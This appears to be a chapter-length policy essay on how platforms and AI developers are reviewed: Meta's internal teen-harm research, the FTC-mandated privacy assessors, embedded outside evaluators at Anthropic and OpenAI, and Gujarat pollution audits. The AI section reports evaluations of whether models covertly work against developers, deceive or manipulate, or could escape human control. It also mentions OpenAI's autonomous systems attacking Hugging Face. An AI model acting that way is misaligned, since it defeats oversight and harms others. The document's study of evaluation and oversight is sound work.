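Meta kept studying teenagers, and in 2023 it began following 4,000 of them in the United States over a school year. In early results, 37 percent used Instagram habitually or without paying much attention to how much, and 28 percent had trouble controlling their use. According to the brief, the study started only after senior leaders resolved a legal dispute about it, and someone on the project objected to giving it a catchy acronym in case the results leaked.

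In another study, which the Oman Observer reported on in 2025, researchers asked teenagers how they felt about their bodies after using Instagram and then examined what they had seen there. Posts that came close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5 percent of what the most dissatisfied group saw, against 3.3 percent for other teenagers. It was unclear whether the posts caused the dissatisfaction, because unhappy teenagers may look for such posts. Meta's moderation tools missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive material that the researchers identified, since the tools were designed to detect posts that broke the rules and most of this material didn't. Stone called the study proof of Meta's commitment to understanding young people. The document was marked not for distribution without permission.

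Former employees have described stricter limits on research into virtual reality. Cayce Savage (2025), who studied children's use of Meta's headsets, told the US Senate in written answers that company lawyers had prevented original research into harm to children. Savage used public app reviews instead, which contained accounts of such harm. Jason Sattizahn (2025), another former researcher, wrote that six whistleblowers from different parts of the company had supplied thousands of pages of documents showing a pattern over nearly a decade. Meta dismissed the disclosures as a false and predetermined story.

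In 2026, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its user research because the 2021 leak had shown how easily people could misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* summarises court documents unredacted the same year, which include an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt. Meta was therefore trying to influence the outside debate about teenagers and social media while withholding research that could have informed it.

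### What managers did with the findings

Researchers in a company can recommend a change, but managers decide whether to make it. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, described one such decision to a jury in Oakland in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). His team measured use of "Take a Break", a tool that suggested a ten-minute pause after a long session. Teenagers had to switch it on themselves, and fewer than 0.165 percent of them did so and then took a break.

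Someone proposed turning it on for everyone by default and letting users turn it off. Managers refused because this would probably lower Instagram's core metrics, which measure how much people use the app. Volichenko testified that if those metrics fell sharply, several levels of leadership would have to explain why to their superiors.

When Instagram launched the tool in December 2021, it announced that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. That is compatible with Volichenko's figures because hardly any teenagers set them. Out of a million, fewer than 1,650 would have switched the tool on and taken a break. A reviewer interested in structural harm would want to know the share of all teenagers whom the tool helped, which managers could see but parents couldn't. AFP's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026) reports similar criticism from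 a witness in the same month. The claim that tools were designed to fail implies intent, which is much harder to show than a low rate of use.

Managers sometimes test a design meant to be healthier and find that it doesn't help. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes a plan to hide the number of likes on posts, which many teenagers found stressful. According to the documents, the company wanted to reduce that stress and improve its reputation. In the tests, hiding likes made no measurable difference to overall wellbeing, and in 2021 the company made it an option for users. This was a reasonable use of in-house research, because the tests showed that the obvious remedy didn't work, and only the company could have run them at that scale.

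In 2024, Meta introduced Instagram accounts for teenagers with several protections on by default, including a reminder to leave the app after an hour. This shows that the company could make such reminders the default, but 41 states had already sued it by then.

### The product risk review

Meta also routinely checks new features, separately from its research. For years, staff reviewers asked whether a planned change might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content, according to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal* (2025). Ha's *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments* (2025) notes that a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission requires the privacy review.

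In May 2025, NPR reported on internal plans to automate up to 90 percent of these assessments. A product team would fill out a questionnaire and get an "instant decision" listing the risks an AI system had identified and the requirements to meet before launch, according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports*. The plans included sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

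Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that products in the EU would go through a separate process. Current and former employees warned that AI might overlook serious risks that people would notice, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated controls had reduced the need for those jobs.

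Automation makes sense for many changes, because a large platform makes too many for people to study each one closely, and software can apply the same requirements every time. But the system has to classify changes as low risk using answers from a team that wants to launch. People could check these classifications by reviewing a random sample of automated approvals. If they reviewed 500 and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 0.6 percent. If the system approved 20,000 changes a year, as many as 120 of them might still be mistakes.

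A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that they can't reveal structural harm that engineers don't foresee, whether a person or a machine reads the answers. An engineer who proposes giving more weight to clips that people watch to the end may have no idea whether the change will lower girls' mood, and would describe it the same way in either case. Only an experiment on users can show the effect, and a holdout test could do so for many changes at once.

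### Outsiders on Meta's terms

Meta has also paid outsiders to judge parts of its work. The best known are the members of the Oversight Board, who include lawyers, journalists and former politicians and began hearing cases in 2020. Meta funds the Board through a trust, which it set up with $130 million, and added another $150 million in 2022. It can't dismiss members or cut their pay over a decision it dislikes, although the Board will eventually need more money.

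Meta has promised to follow the Board's rulings on whether a post should come down or go back up, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta must answer publicly but may refuse. Members have considerable independence in how they are appointed and paid, and real power over individual posts.

The Oversight Board has limited access to evidence about how the product works. When it reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, it asked Facebook whether the platform's design had amplified Trump's posts and whether the company had studied any link between its design and the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook declined to answer. The Board upheld the suspension but objected to the lack of a time limit, and it recommended that Facebook investigate its own role. The Board could not order an investigation or carry one out with Facebook's data.

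The Board's job also excludes most structural harm. A user can appeal Facebook's removal of a post, but a girl whose feed gradually lowers her mood has no single decision to appeal. Völkerrechtsblog's *Platforms as Sites of Experimentation* (2026) argues that appeals bodies like the Board leave the underlying design beyond the public's reach, and proposes a separate council to oversee it. That council would need access to experimental results and the ability to request new experiments, or it would have the same problem as the Board.

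The human rights assessments Meta commissions have a broader subject but less power. Business for Social Responsibility's 2018 report on Myanmar covered far more than individual posts, and Facebook published it. For India, the company hired the law firm Foley Hoag, whose assessors interviewed about 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society. In 2022 Meta published only a short summary, despite requests from human rights groups for the full report. Some interviewees had accused the company of political bias in moderating content, but the assessors reached no conclusion on the accusation.

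Interviews are a good way to find abuses that people have seen or suffered. But people in Myanmar could not tell an interviewer whether Facebook's ranking software had spread hatred of the Rohingya further than a chronological feed would have. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the software had done so. Assessors would need ranking logs or experiments to settle the question, and Facebook controlled both.

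When a company publishes only a summary, readers also have to trust its description of what the outsiders found. A New Mexico jury found in 2026 that Meta had lied 26 times, including about an outside investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

### What in-house review would need

Meta's research shows why in-house review is worth keeping. Its staff could survey tens of thousands of people, match the answers to their activity in the app, and test a new design on users within weeks. Outsiders might wait years for the same data. Several of Meta's researchers were also frank about what they found, even though they worked for the company.

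The problem arose between the finding and the decision. Meta chose the measures, held the data, and appointed and paid the researchers. The executives who judged the results were also responsible for growth. Users usually saw none of this, and nobody could overrule the executives while the process stayed inside the company. This arrangement lacks a public mandate, its procedure is weak, and only Meta can measure its results.

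Four changes would improve the procedure. First, researchers should report to someone outside the product teams, such as a committee of the company's directors, and that committee should set their budget. The head of research should be able to delay a launch until the committee has heard the evidence. Volichenko described managers who feared having to explain a fall in use, and a separate reporting line would make them explain a rise in harm as well. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the directors still answer to shareholders.

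The company should also preserve its findings. Researchers would register each study before it began, stating what they would measure and what result would trigger action, and keep the results even if managers stopped the study early. Whoever stopped it would have to record the reason. If Facebook had done this with Mercury, an outsider could now check whether the researchers had decided before seeing the results that expectation effects would be a reason to stop. The rule would have to cover work that lawyers supervise, because a company could otherwise use legal privilege to keep a damaging study out of the record. The subject line of Zuckerberg's 2021 email about research included the words "privileged and confidential".

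A duty to publish is harder to design. The Tennessee witness had a point about misrepresentation, since many people read "one in three teen girls" as one in three of all girls. But Meta added its notes on method only after the leak. If it had published the study with those notes, readers would have known the denominator from the start. The duty should cover reassuring results as well as bad ones, and apply to all large platforms, or it would punish the companies that do the most research. Thorburn and colleagues worry that companies would stop testing, so the duty should also require a minimum amount of research. Chats and early drafts could stay private.

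Finally, researchers who disagree with a decision need protection. The company should record their objections with the decision, and they should be able to take the evidence to a regulator without losing their jobs. Haugen, Savage and Sattizahn all disclosed what they knew after leaving or while preparing to leave. A company would hear such warnings earlier if staff could raise them without ending their careers there.

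A company that adopted all these safeguards voluntarily could easily drop them in a bad quarter. Zuckerberg sent his email one day after the first damaging story about teenage girls. If the law required the safeguards, executives could not drop them so quickly, and the researchers' evidence would reach someone who could act on it.

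## Outside evaluators invited in by AI companies

Meta's researchers had good data but little say over what happened to their findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried a mixture of in-house and third-party review. People employed by outside organisations worked in the companies' offices and used some of their internal systems.

Outside evaluators had tested AI models before, under tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and that the company approved their publications, to protect confidential information and check facts. OpenAI offered to pay all the evaluators regardless of their findings, and some declined payment.

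In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outsiders ongoing "employee-like access" and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. By then the public had learned that OpenAI's autonomous AI systems had attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic hosted six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, and gave them equipment, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company did this because it can't publish safety evidence that would help criminals or competitors, but evaluators can study that evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

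OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in a large training run. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) fairly compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

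Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will see a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts. It acknowledges that this is not employee-like access. Staff can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. This is a serious gap because internal messages can contain evidence that formal documents rarely do, such as Mark Zuckerberg's email about changing Meta's research on social issues. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist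 yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, which removes one common pressure on auditors. However, Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and sell use of their models, and OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs.

The terms of publication differ more. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what falls into those categories. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for delays before publication.

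Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are more protective in one respect, because OpenAI may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI won't confirm something.

Transluce will also give its full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to it. Meta's researchers had no such way to bypass the executives responsible for growth. This is a better kind of internal appeal, but it is still internal because the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

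### The first findings

METR published the first two reports from its work at Anthropic in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that, to produce them, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed staff about fifteen times, and studied internal data on test scores, computing and the use of AI.

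METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Reporting this range is useful because a company announcing its own progress could have picked just one of these figures.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. METR did list the important evidence it could not discuss. The report is better than Meta's summary of its human rights assessment in India, which Meta wrote itself, but the public still has to trust METR's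 judgement.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. When the evidence is uncertain, people can dispute whether such a threshold has been crossed, and the same is true of a trigger for harm to users' mood. METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

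### How far the evaluators resemble bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, and Anthropic has compared the METR team to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. Both groups see confidential records and, unlike an auditor who visits once a year, can follow problems as they develop.

Unlike American bank examiners, the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have only the rights that the companies agreed to give them. Bank examiners can demand a bank's records and question its officers under oath, and their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives.

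Gyges (2026) makes this point harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that Anthropic could throw METR out. OpenAI doesn't need to remove an evaluator, because its pilots end after a few weeks or months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI to agree to the second.

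Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that free tokens are worth money, and that METR received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors meant the money for METR but admits having no proof.

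The social ties are more worrying than the tokens, because friends can go easy on one another without being told to. METR could buy its own tokens, and in August 2026 it reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Gyges wrote before METR published its reports. METR's partial disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, but it is weak because METR agreed with the company's main conclusion.

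Banking also suggests that the source of the money matters less than who controls it. American national banks pay for their own supervision, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them after a bad report. METR is more open than bank examiners, who keep most of their findings about individual banks secret.

### Turning invitations into obligations

In January 2026, months before these arrangements began, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed stricter reviews in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI, using non-public information, and to judge the companies' practices against relevant standards.

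One proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. The first level matches the best practice of early 2026, and the proposal recommends it as a minimum for all frontier developers. The second, its near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to have more access, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third and fourth levels.

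METR's work at Anthropic has some features of the second level, since METR's staff used internal data and interviewed employees. But METR's first assessment covered one question about the company, so it was much narrower than an audit of the whole organisation.

To protect their independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Auditors would also choose their own measures, and their findings would expire when the system changed enough to make them unreliable. OpenAI's power to approve Transluce's staff fits poorly with this standard, though a company needs some way to screen visitors for security.

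Brundage and colleagues propose making audits harder to avoid by requiring them in government purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. A company could refuse an audit but would lose those sales. Governments would also require AI suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, and insurers may want an audit before they offer cover.

They would also set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the accountants of companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit, but the government would approve its standards, and it could strike off bad auditors. It resembles the oversight board in Raji's scheme and would give private reviewers a public mandate they now lack. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the audits, and that is a reason to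 have someone else write the accreditation rules.

In 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection from lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not pass the state senate that year. Legal protection would encourage companies to seek review without requiring it, but it would also tempt them to choose the most lenient certifier, so someone would have to re-examine a sample of the certificates.

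Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A licence would therefore certify little more than the auditor's opinion. Cotra prefers publishing the evidence, but in METR's experience at Anthropic, the company removed most of the best evidence.

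Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### What it would take to study effects on users

The assessments of autumn 2026 mainly cover safety and security, such as whether a model deceives its developers or could help build more dangerous models. None measures whether people who use a chatbot every day become lonelier or more depressed. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, but it will examine OpenAI's tests of its models rather than users' health. OpenAI's separate Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises the company.

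Brundage and colleagues include addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover. Listing more risks would not be enough, though, because transcripts might reveal a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm but not a slow rise in loneliness.

Suppose a company makes its chatbot warmer, and the heaviest users gradually see less of their friends. A six-month holdout test could detect this by comparing how lonely people in each group felt and how often they saw friends. If the heaviest users are 1 percent of the total and the company samples at random, it would need about 627,000 users per group, by the formula used earlier, to detect a change of 0.05 standard deviations among the heaviest users.

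A large chatbot company could run this test easily, but visiting evaluators would need its help. They would need the right to request the test and follow it for months, so six weeks would be too short. The company would also have to keep the old model running, which costs money and may be unsafe if the new version fixes a security flaw.

The team would also need different skills. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they assess, EconoTimes reports. This work would need epidemiologists and psychologists as well as people who can test software. They would at least start with better instruments than the researchers Cotra describes have, because questionnaires for depression and loneliness already exist.

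METR and Apollo also have no public mandate to decide how much extra loneliness is too much. A legislature or regulator would have to set the threshold and require the company to respond when a study found that the increase had reached it.

Confidentiality would be less of an obstacle in assessments of structural harm. Anthropic removed METR's evidence because it might have helped competitors build better models, but knowing that users' loneliness scores rose would not help them do that. A contract or law could therefore let a company withhold how its model works, but not the size of the harm, the number of people studied or which groups did worst.

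## The assessor the US Federal Trade Commission required at Facebook

Anthropic invited METR to work inside the company, whereas Facebook has had an outside reviewer for more than a decade because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required one. The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, did so in a privacy settlement. This is one of the longest-running cases of compulsory third-party review of a platform, and the FTC has already had to rewrite the rules once.

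### The 2012 order

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Photos, for example, stayed accessible after people had deleted their accounts. Facebook settled in November 2011 without admitting wrongdoing, and the order became final in 2012. The settlement included no fine because, as the FTC (2012) explained, the law allowed civil penalties only if Facebook later broke the order.

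The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2012) required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme for 20 years. Facebook had to put named employees in charge, list the foreseeable risks to users' information, and design and test controls against them. A control is any routine meant to prevent a problem, such as a rule that a lawyer must approve a new use of data. Facebook wrote the controls itself. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls.

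Facebook also had to obtain a report from an independent professional, covering the first six months and then every two years. It chose the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). The first report went straight to the FTC. Facebook kept the later ones and had ten days to hand them over if the FTC asked.

The assessor had to certify that the controls were effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. Accountants use that phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence. The FTC worded the requirement oddly, telling the assessor to certify that the controls worked rather than to determine whether they did. An assessor who couldn't certify this would have left Facebook without a document it was legally required to get.

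### Why PwC could give Facebook a clean report

In 2014 a personality quiz on Facebook collected data about the people who took it and their friends, as Facebook's rules then allowed. The developer sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned of the sale in late 2015, according to Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018), and later estimates put the number of people affected at up to 87 million.

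PwC's April 2017 report covered the two years from February 2015, during which Facebook found out about the sale. PwC still concluded that the controls had worked well enough throughout. The public learned of this a year later, when the campaign group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy. PwC's earlier reports had been just as favourable, according to the Daily Herald.

One reason is that PwC tested Facebook's controls against Facebook's own description of them. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes PwC's opinion, which was based on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion". If that description left out a risk, PwC could test every control on the list and still miss it.

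PwC may also have been unaware of the leak. The redactions make it impossible to tell, but the 2012 order did not expressly require Facebook to report known incidents to the assessor. Facebook had to keep documents that called its compliance into question and show them to the FTC on request, but this was little help unless the FTC knew what to request.

PwC's letters also show that it thought it was working for Facebook. In 2015 the FTC asked how the assessment had covered companies that Facebook had bought. PwC sent its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", to forward to the FTC, and offered to speak to the FTC's staff. It explained that it had left out affiliates that still operated independently. The FTC asked about acquisitions again in 2017 and again received the answer through Facebook. Its staff were evidently reading the reports and had noticed a possible gap, but they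 asked about which companies the assessment covered, not what had happened to anyone's data.

### Checking controls and testing outcomes

Suppose a platform forbids app developers to sell data and has staff investigate those who do. An assessor can confirm that the rule exists, then check the files on 50 investigations to see whether staff followed the procedure. PwC did some work of this second kind, since its report had a section on its tests and their results. But if the procedure only requires staff to get the developer's promise to delete the data, the data could stay on sale even if staff followed the procedure in all 50 cases.

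To test the outcome, the assessor would have to look at the data, for example by creating accounts for invented people, marking their details as private, registering an ordinary app and seeing what the app could extract. A test like this might well have caught a problem at Facebook. The FTC later alleged that many developers kept receiving data about users' friends after the company had promised to stop giving it to apps. In that situation, a control can look adequate in the company's documents even though a test app would still receive the data.

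Outcome tests can still miss rare abuses. If one app in a thousand misuses data and the assessor examines 60 at random, the chance of picking at least one of the bad ones is about 6 percent. An assessor therefore also needs to hear about every incident the company has already found. Facebook knew about Cambridge Analytica, so the assessor could have learned about it from the company without any sampling.

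### The 2019 settlement

The FTC began investigating in 2018 and concluded that Facebook had broken the 2012 order. Among other things, it alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules less strictly against developers who brought in a lot of revenue. In July 2019 Facebook agreed, again without admitting the allegations, to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue for the previous year. It also accepted a much stricter order, which took effect in April 2020.

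Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Facebook still selects and hires the assessor. But a new privacy committee of independent board members must approve the choice, and management cannot dismiss the assessor unless a majority of the committee agrees. The FTC must also approve the choice, and it said in 2019 that it can remove the assessor. The assessor meets the committee every quarter, partly without managers present.

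The new order also changed what the assessor has to do. The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses, list the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence is sufficient. No finding may rely mainly on what management says. The assessor must give the FTC all its files on request, including any that contain trade secrets. The order covers WhatsApp by name, which matters because PwC had left out affiliates that Facebook ran separately.

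Facebook must tell the assessor all material facts. If it confirms that an outside app or company has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. This rule would have covered the Cambridge Analytica case. Facebook can withhold material from the assessor if it has a reasonable claim of legal privilege, which is a sizeable exception to its duty to supply evidence.

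Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it, and Meta has since begun to automate these reviews. For riskier products, it must also record any safeguards it knew about but rejected, and why it rejected them. Mark Zuckerberg must certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complies, and a false certification can bring civil and criminal penalties, according to the FTC (2019).

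Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, voted against the settlement. According to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), they argued that it didn't fix the problems behind the violations or do enough to deter new ones. Chopra stressed that Facebook could keep making money from mass data collection, and Slaughter would have preferred to take the company and Zuckerberg to court. The majority replied that a court would probably have ordered less, and that Congress should decide how far companies may profit from personal data.

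The majority was probably right about the courts, because judges usually limit their orders to the violations that an agency has proved. But the dissenters were asking whether the settlement would work, and it could have been too weak even if it was the best the FTC could get.

### What the new assessor found

Facebook hired the consulting firm Protiviti, which in the summer of 2021 delivered a 230-page report on the programme's first six months. The news service MLex obtained parts of the report through a public records request. Swift (2021) reports in *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* that Protiviti thought the structure sensible and the foundations in place, but found that "substantial additional work" remained. The firm also found that Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas and needed to strengthen independent standards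 and oversight on privacy.

Protiviti's verdict was very different from PwC's. The new instructions are a likely reason, but the timing may also have mattered. Protiviti was assessing a programme that had barely started, and a company that has just paid $5 billion may find early criticism easier to accept. Facebook replied that the report did exactly what the order required, and promised to give its privacy staff a stronger oversight role.

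Protiviti also tested whether outside apps could reach only the data they were supposed to reach, which sounds closer to an outcome test than anything known about PwC's work. Outsiders can't judge how good the test was, because the published version of the assessment blacks out the method. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) reports that the published version also omits how many documents Protiviti read and how many people it interviewed. Meta said the redactions protected confidential commercial information.

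Anthropic also removed much of the evidence from METR's public report. In Facebook's case, however, the FTC can read Protiviti's full report, demand the working papers and act on them, so Facebook is not the only informed reader. The secrecy still prevents users from telling whether the FTC is doing its job.

Alan Butler, EPIC's president, told MLex that Facebook had made the platform easier for users to manage but had not changed its basic business of collecting data about them. An assessor could not have changed that, because the order required Facebook to manage privacy risks, not to collect less data.

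### The FTC's attempt to tighten the order

In May 2023 the FTC proposed new restrictions on Meta, citing Protiviti's findings as grounds. It alleged that the gaps Protiviti found posed substantial risks to the public, that some apps had kept receiving users' data for longer than Meta had said, and that a messaging service for children had let them talk to people their parents hadn't approved. The restrictions would have stopped Meta from profiting from minors' data. They would also have stopped it from launching any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps.

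Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called this a "political stunt" based on old incidents and on an assessment of the programme's first months. Meta (2024) later said in a filing that it had addressed all of Protiviti's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment supported the programme's design. The complaint about timing is partly fair, because the FTC was relying on a two-year-old report when the next one was almost due, and the errors in the children's service dated from 2017 to 2019, before the stricter order existed.

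A more serious problem with the proposed ban on launches was that it would give a lot of power to a private firm that Meta selects and pays. A law firm's commentary, *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), objected that the ban would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" at Meta. An honest assessor will nearly always find some gap at a company this large, and would then have to decide whether it was material while thousands of engineers waited. The assessor would be under enormous pressure to call the gap minor.

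Even without a ban on launches, Meta now has a reason to want a more lenient assessor, because the FTC used criticisms from the assessor, Protiviti, as evidence. The FTC can reject Meta's choice, which limits this risk, but officials may find it hard to spot a lenient assessor before it has written anything.

None of these objections decided the matter, because the two sides disagreed about who had the authority to change the order. Meta argued that only a federal court did. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that at a hearing in November 2024, commissioner Andrew Ferguson asked why the FTC was rewriting an order it believed Meta had broken instead of asking a court to hold the company in contempt. In January 2025 the FTC ruled that it had the authority to reopen the order, and Ferguson, who was about to become its chair, agreed.

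Four months later an appeals court gave Meta a partial victory. The FTC had treated the 2020 terms as its own administrative order, separate from the court order that imposed the fine. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Judge Randolph (2025) held that the terms were also part of the court's order, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider Meta's objections. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that in November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC made its proposal, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction. A ranking algorithm can change many times in that period, so a reviewer of structural harm would need some power to order temporary measures during litigation.

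### What carries over from privacy to structural harm

The FTC's orders concern what Facebook does with people's information, so a feed that used data exactly as users had agreed could pass every assessment and still lower teenage girls' mood. A separate $17 billion settlement between Meta and 52 attorneys general in 2026 covered the company's treatment of teenagers. Greene (2026) criticises that settlement on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Meta's $17 Billion Settlement is a Bad Deal for Teens*.

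Some of the 2020 rules would still have helped in the cases of structural harm at Meta. If the company had been required to give an assessor all material facts about users' mental health, it would have had to disclose the results of Project Mercury, its abandoned experiment on giving up Facebook, unless it could claim legal privilege. Managers who refused to turn on "Take a Break" by default would have had to record why they rejected a known safeguard. The assessor could then have raised that decision with the directors without managers present.

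The rule on reporting incidents would be harder to apply to structural harm. A slow decline in mood never produces a day on which 500 users are harmed, so the company would have nothing to report. An equivalent rule would require the company to report holdout tests on a fixed schedule, whatever the results. The assessor would check that the company had assigned users at random and had not dropped inconvenient groups, and would repeat the analysis from the raw data.

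A review of structural harm would also need a different source for its standard. In the privacy cases, the FTC could hold Facebook to its own promises to users, but Facebook never promised that its feed wouldn't make teenagers sadder.

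## Auditors paid by the audited: factories in Gujarat and hiring tools in New York

Meta still chooses and pays the firm that assesses its privacy programme, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. Facebook's history can't show how much this matters, because the FTC changed many other rules before Protiviti took over from PwC. Economists tested this arrangement in a randomized experiment on auditors who measured factory pollution in Gujarat, India. New York City later required audits of hiring software and let employers choose and pay the auditors.

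### How Gujarat's factories bought clean reports

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections had failed to control pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each highly polluting plant had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm's staff made three visits of about a day each to measure what came out of the chimneys and waste pipes. They reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which could have the plant closed or its electricity cut off.

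The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing false readings, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. People in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The board's officials distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

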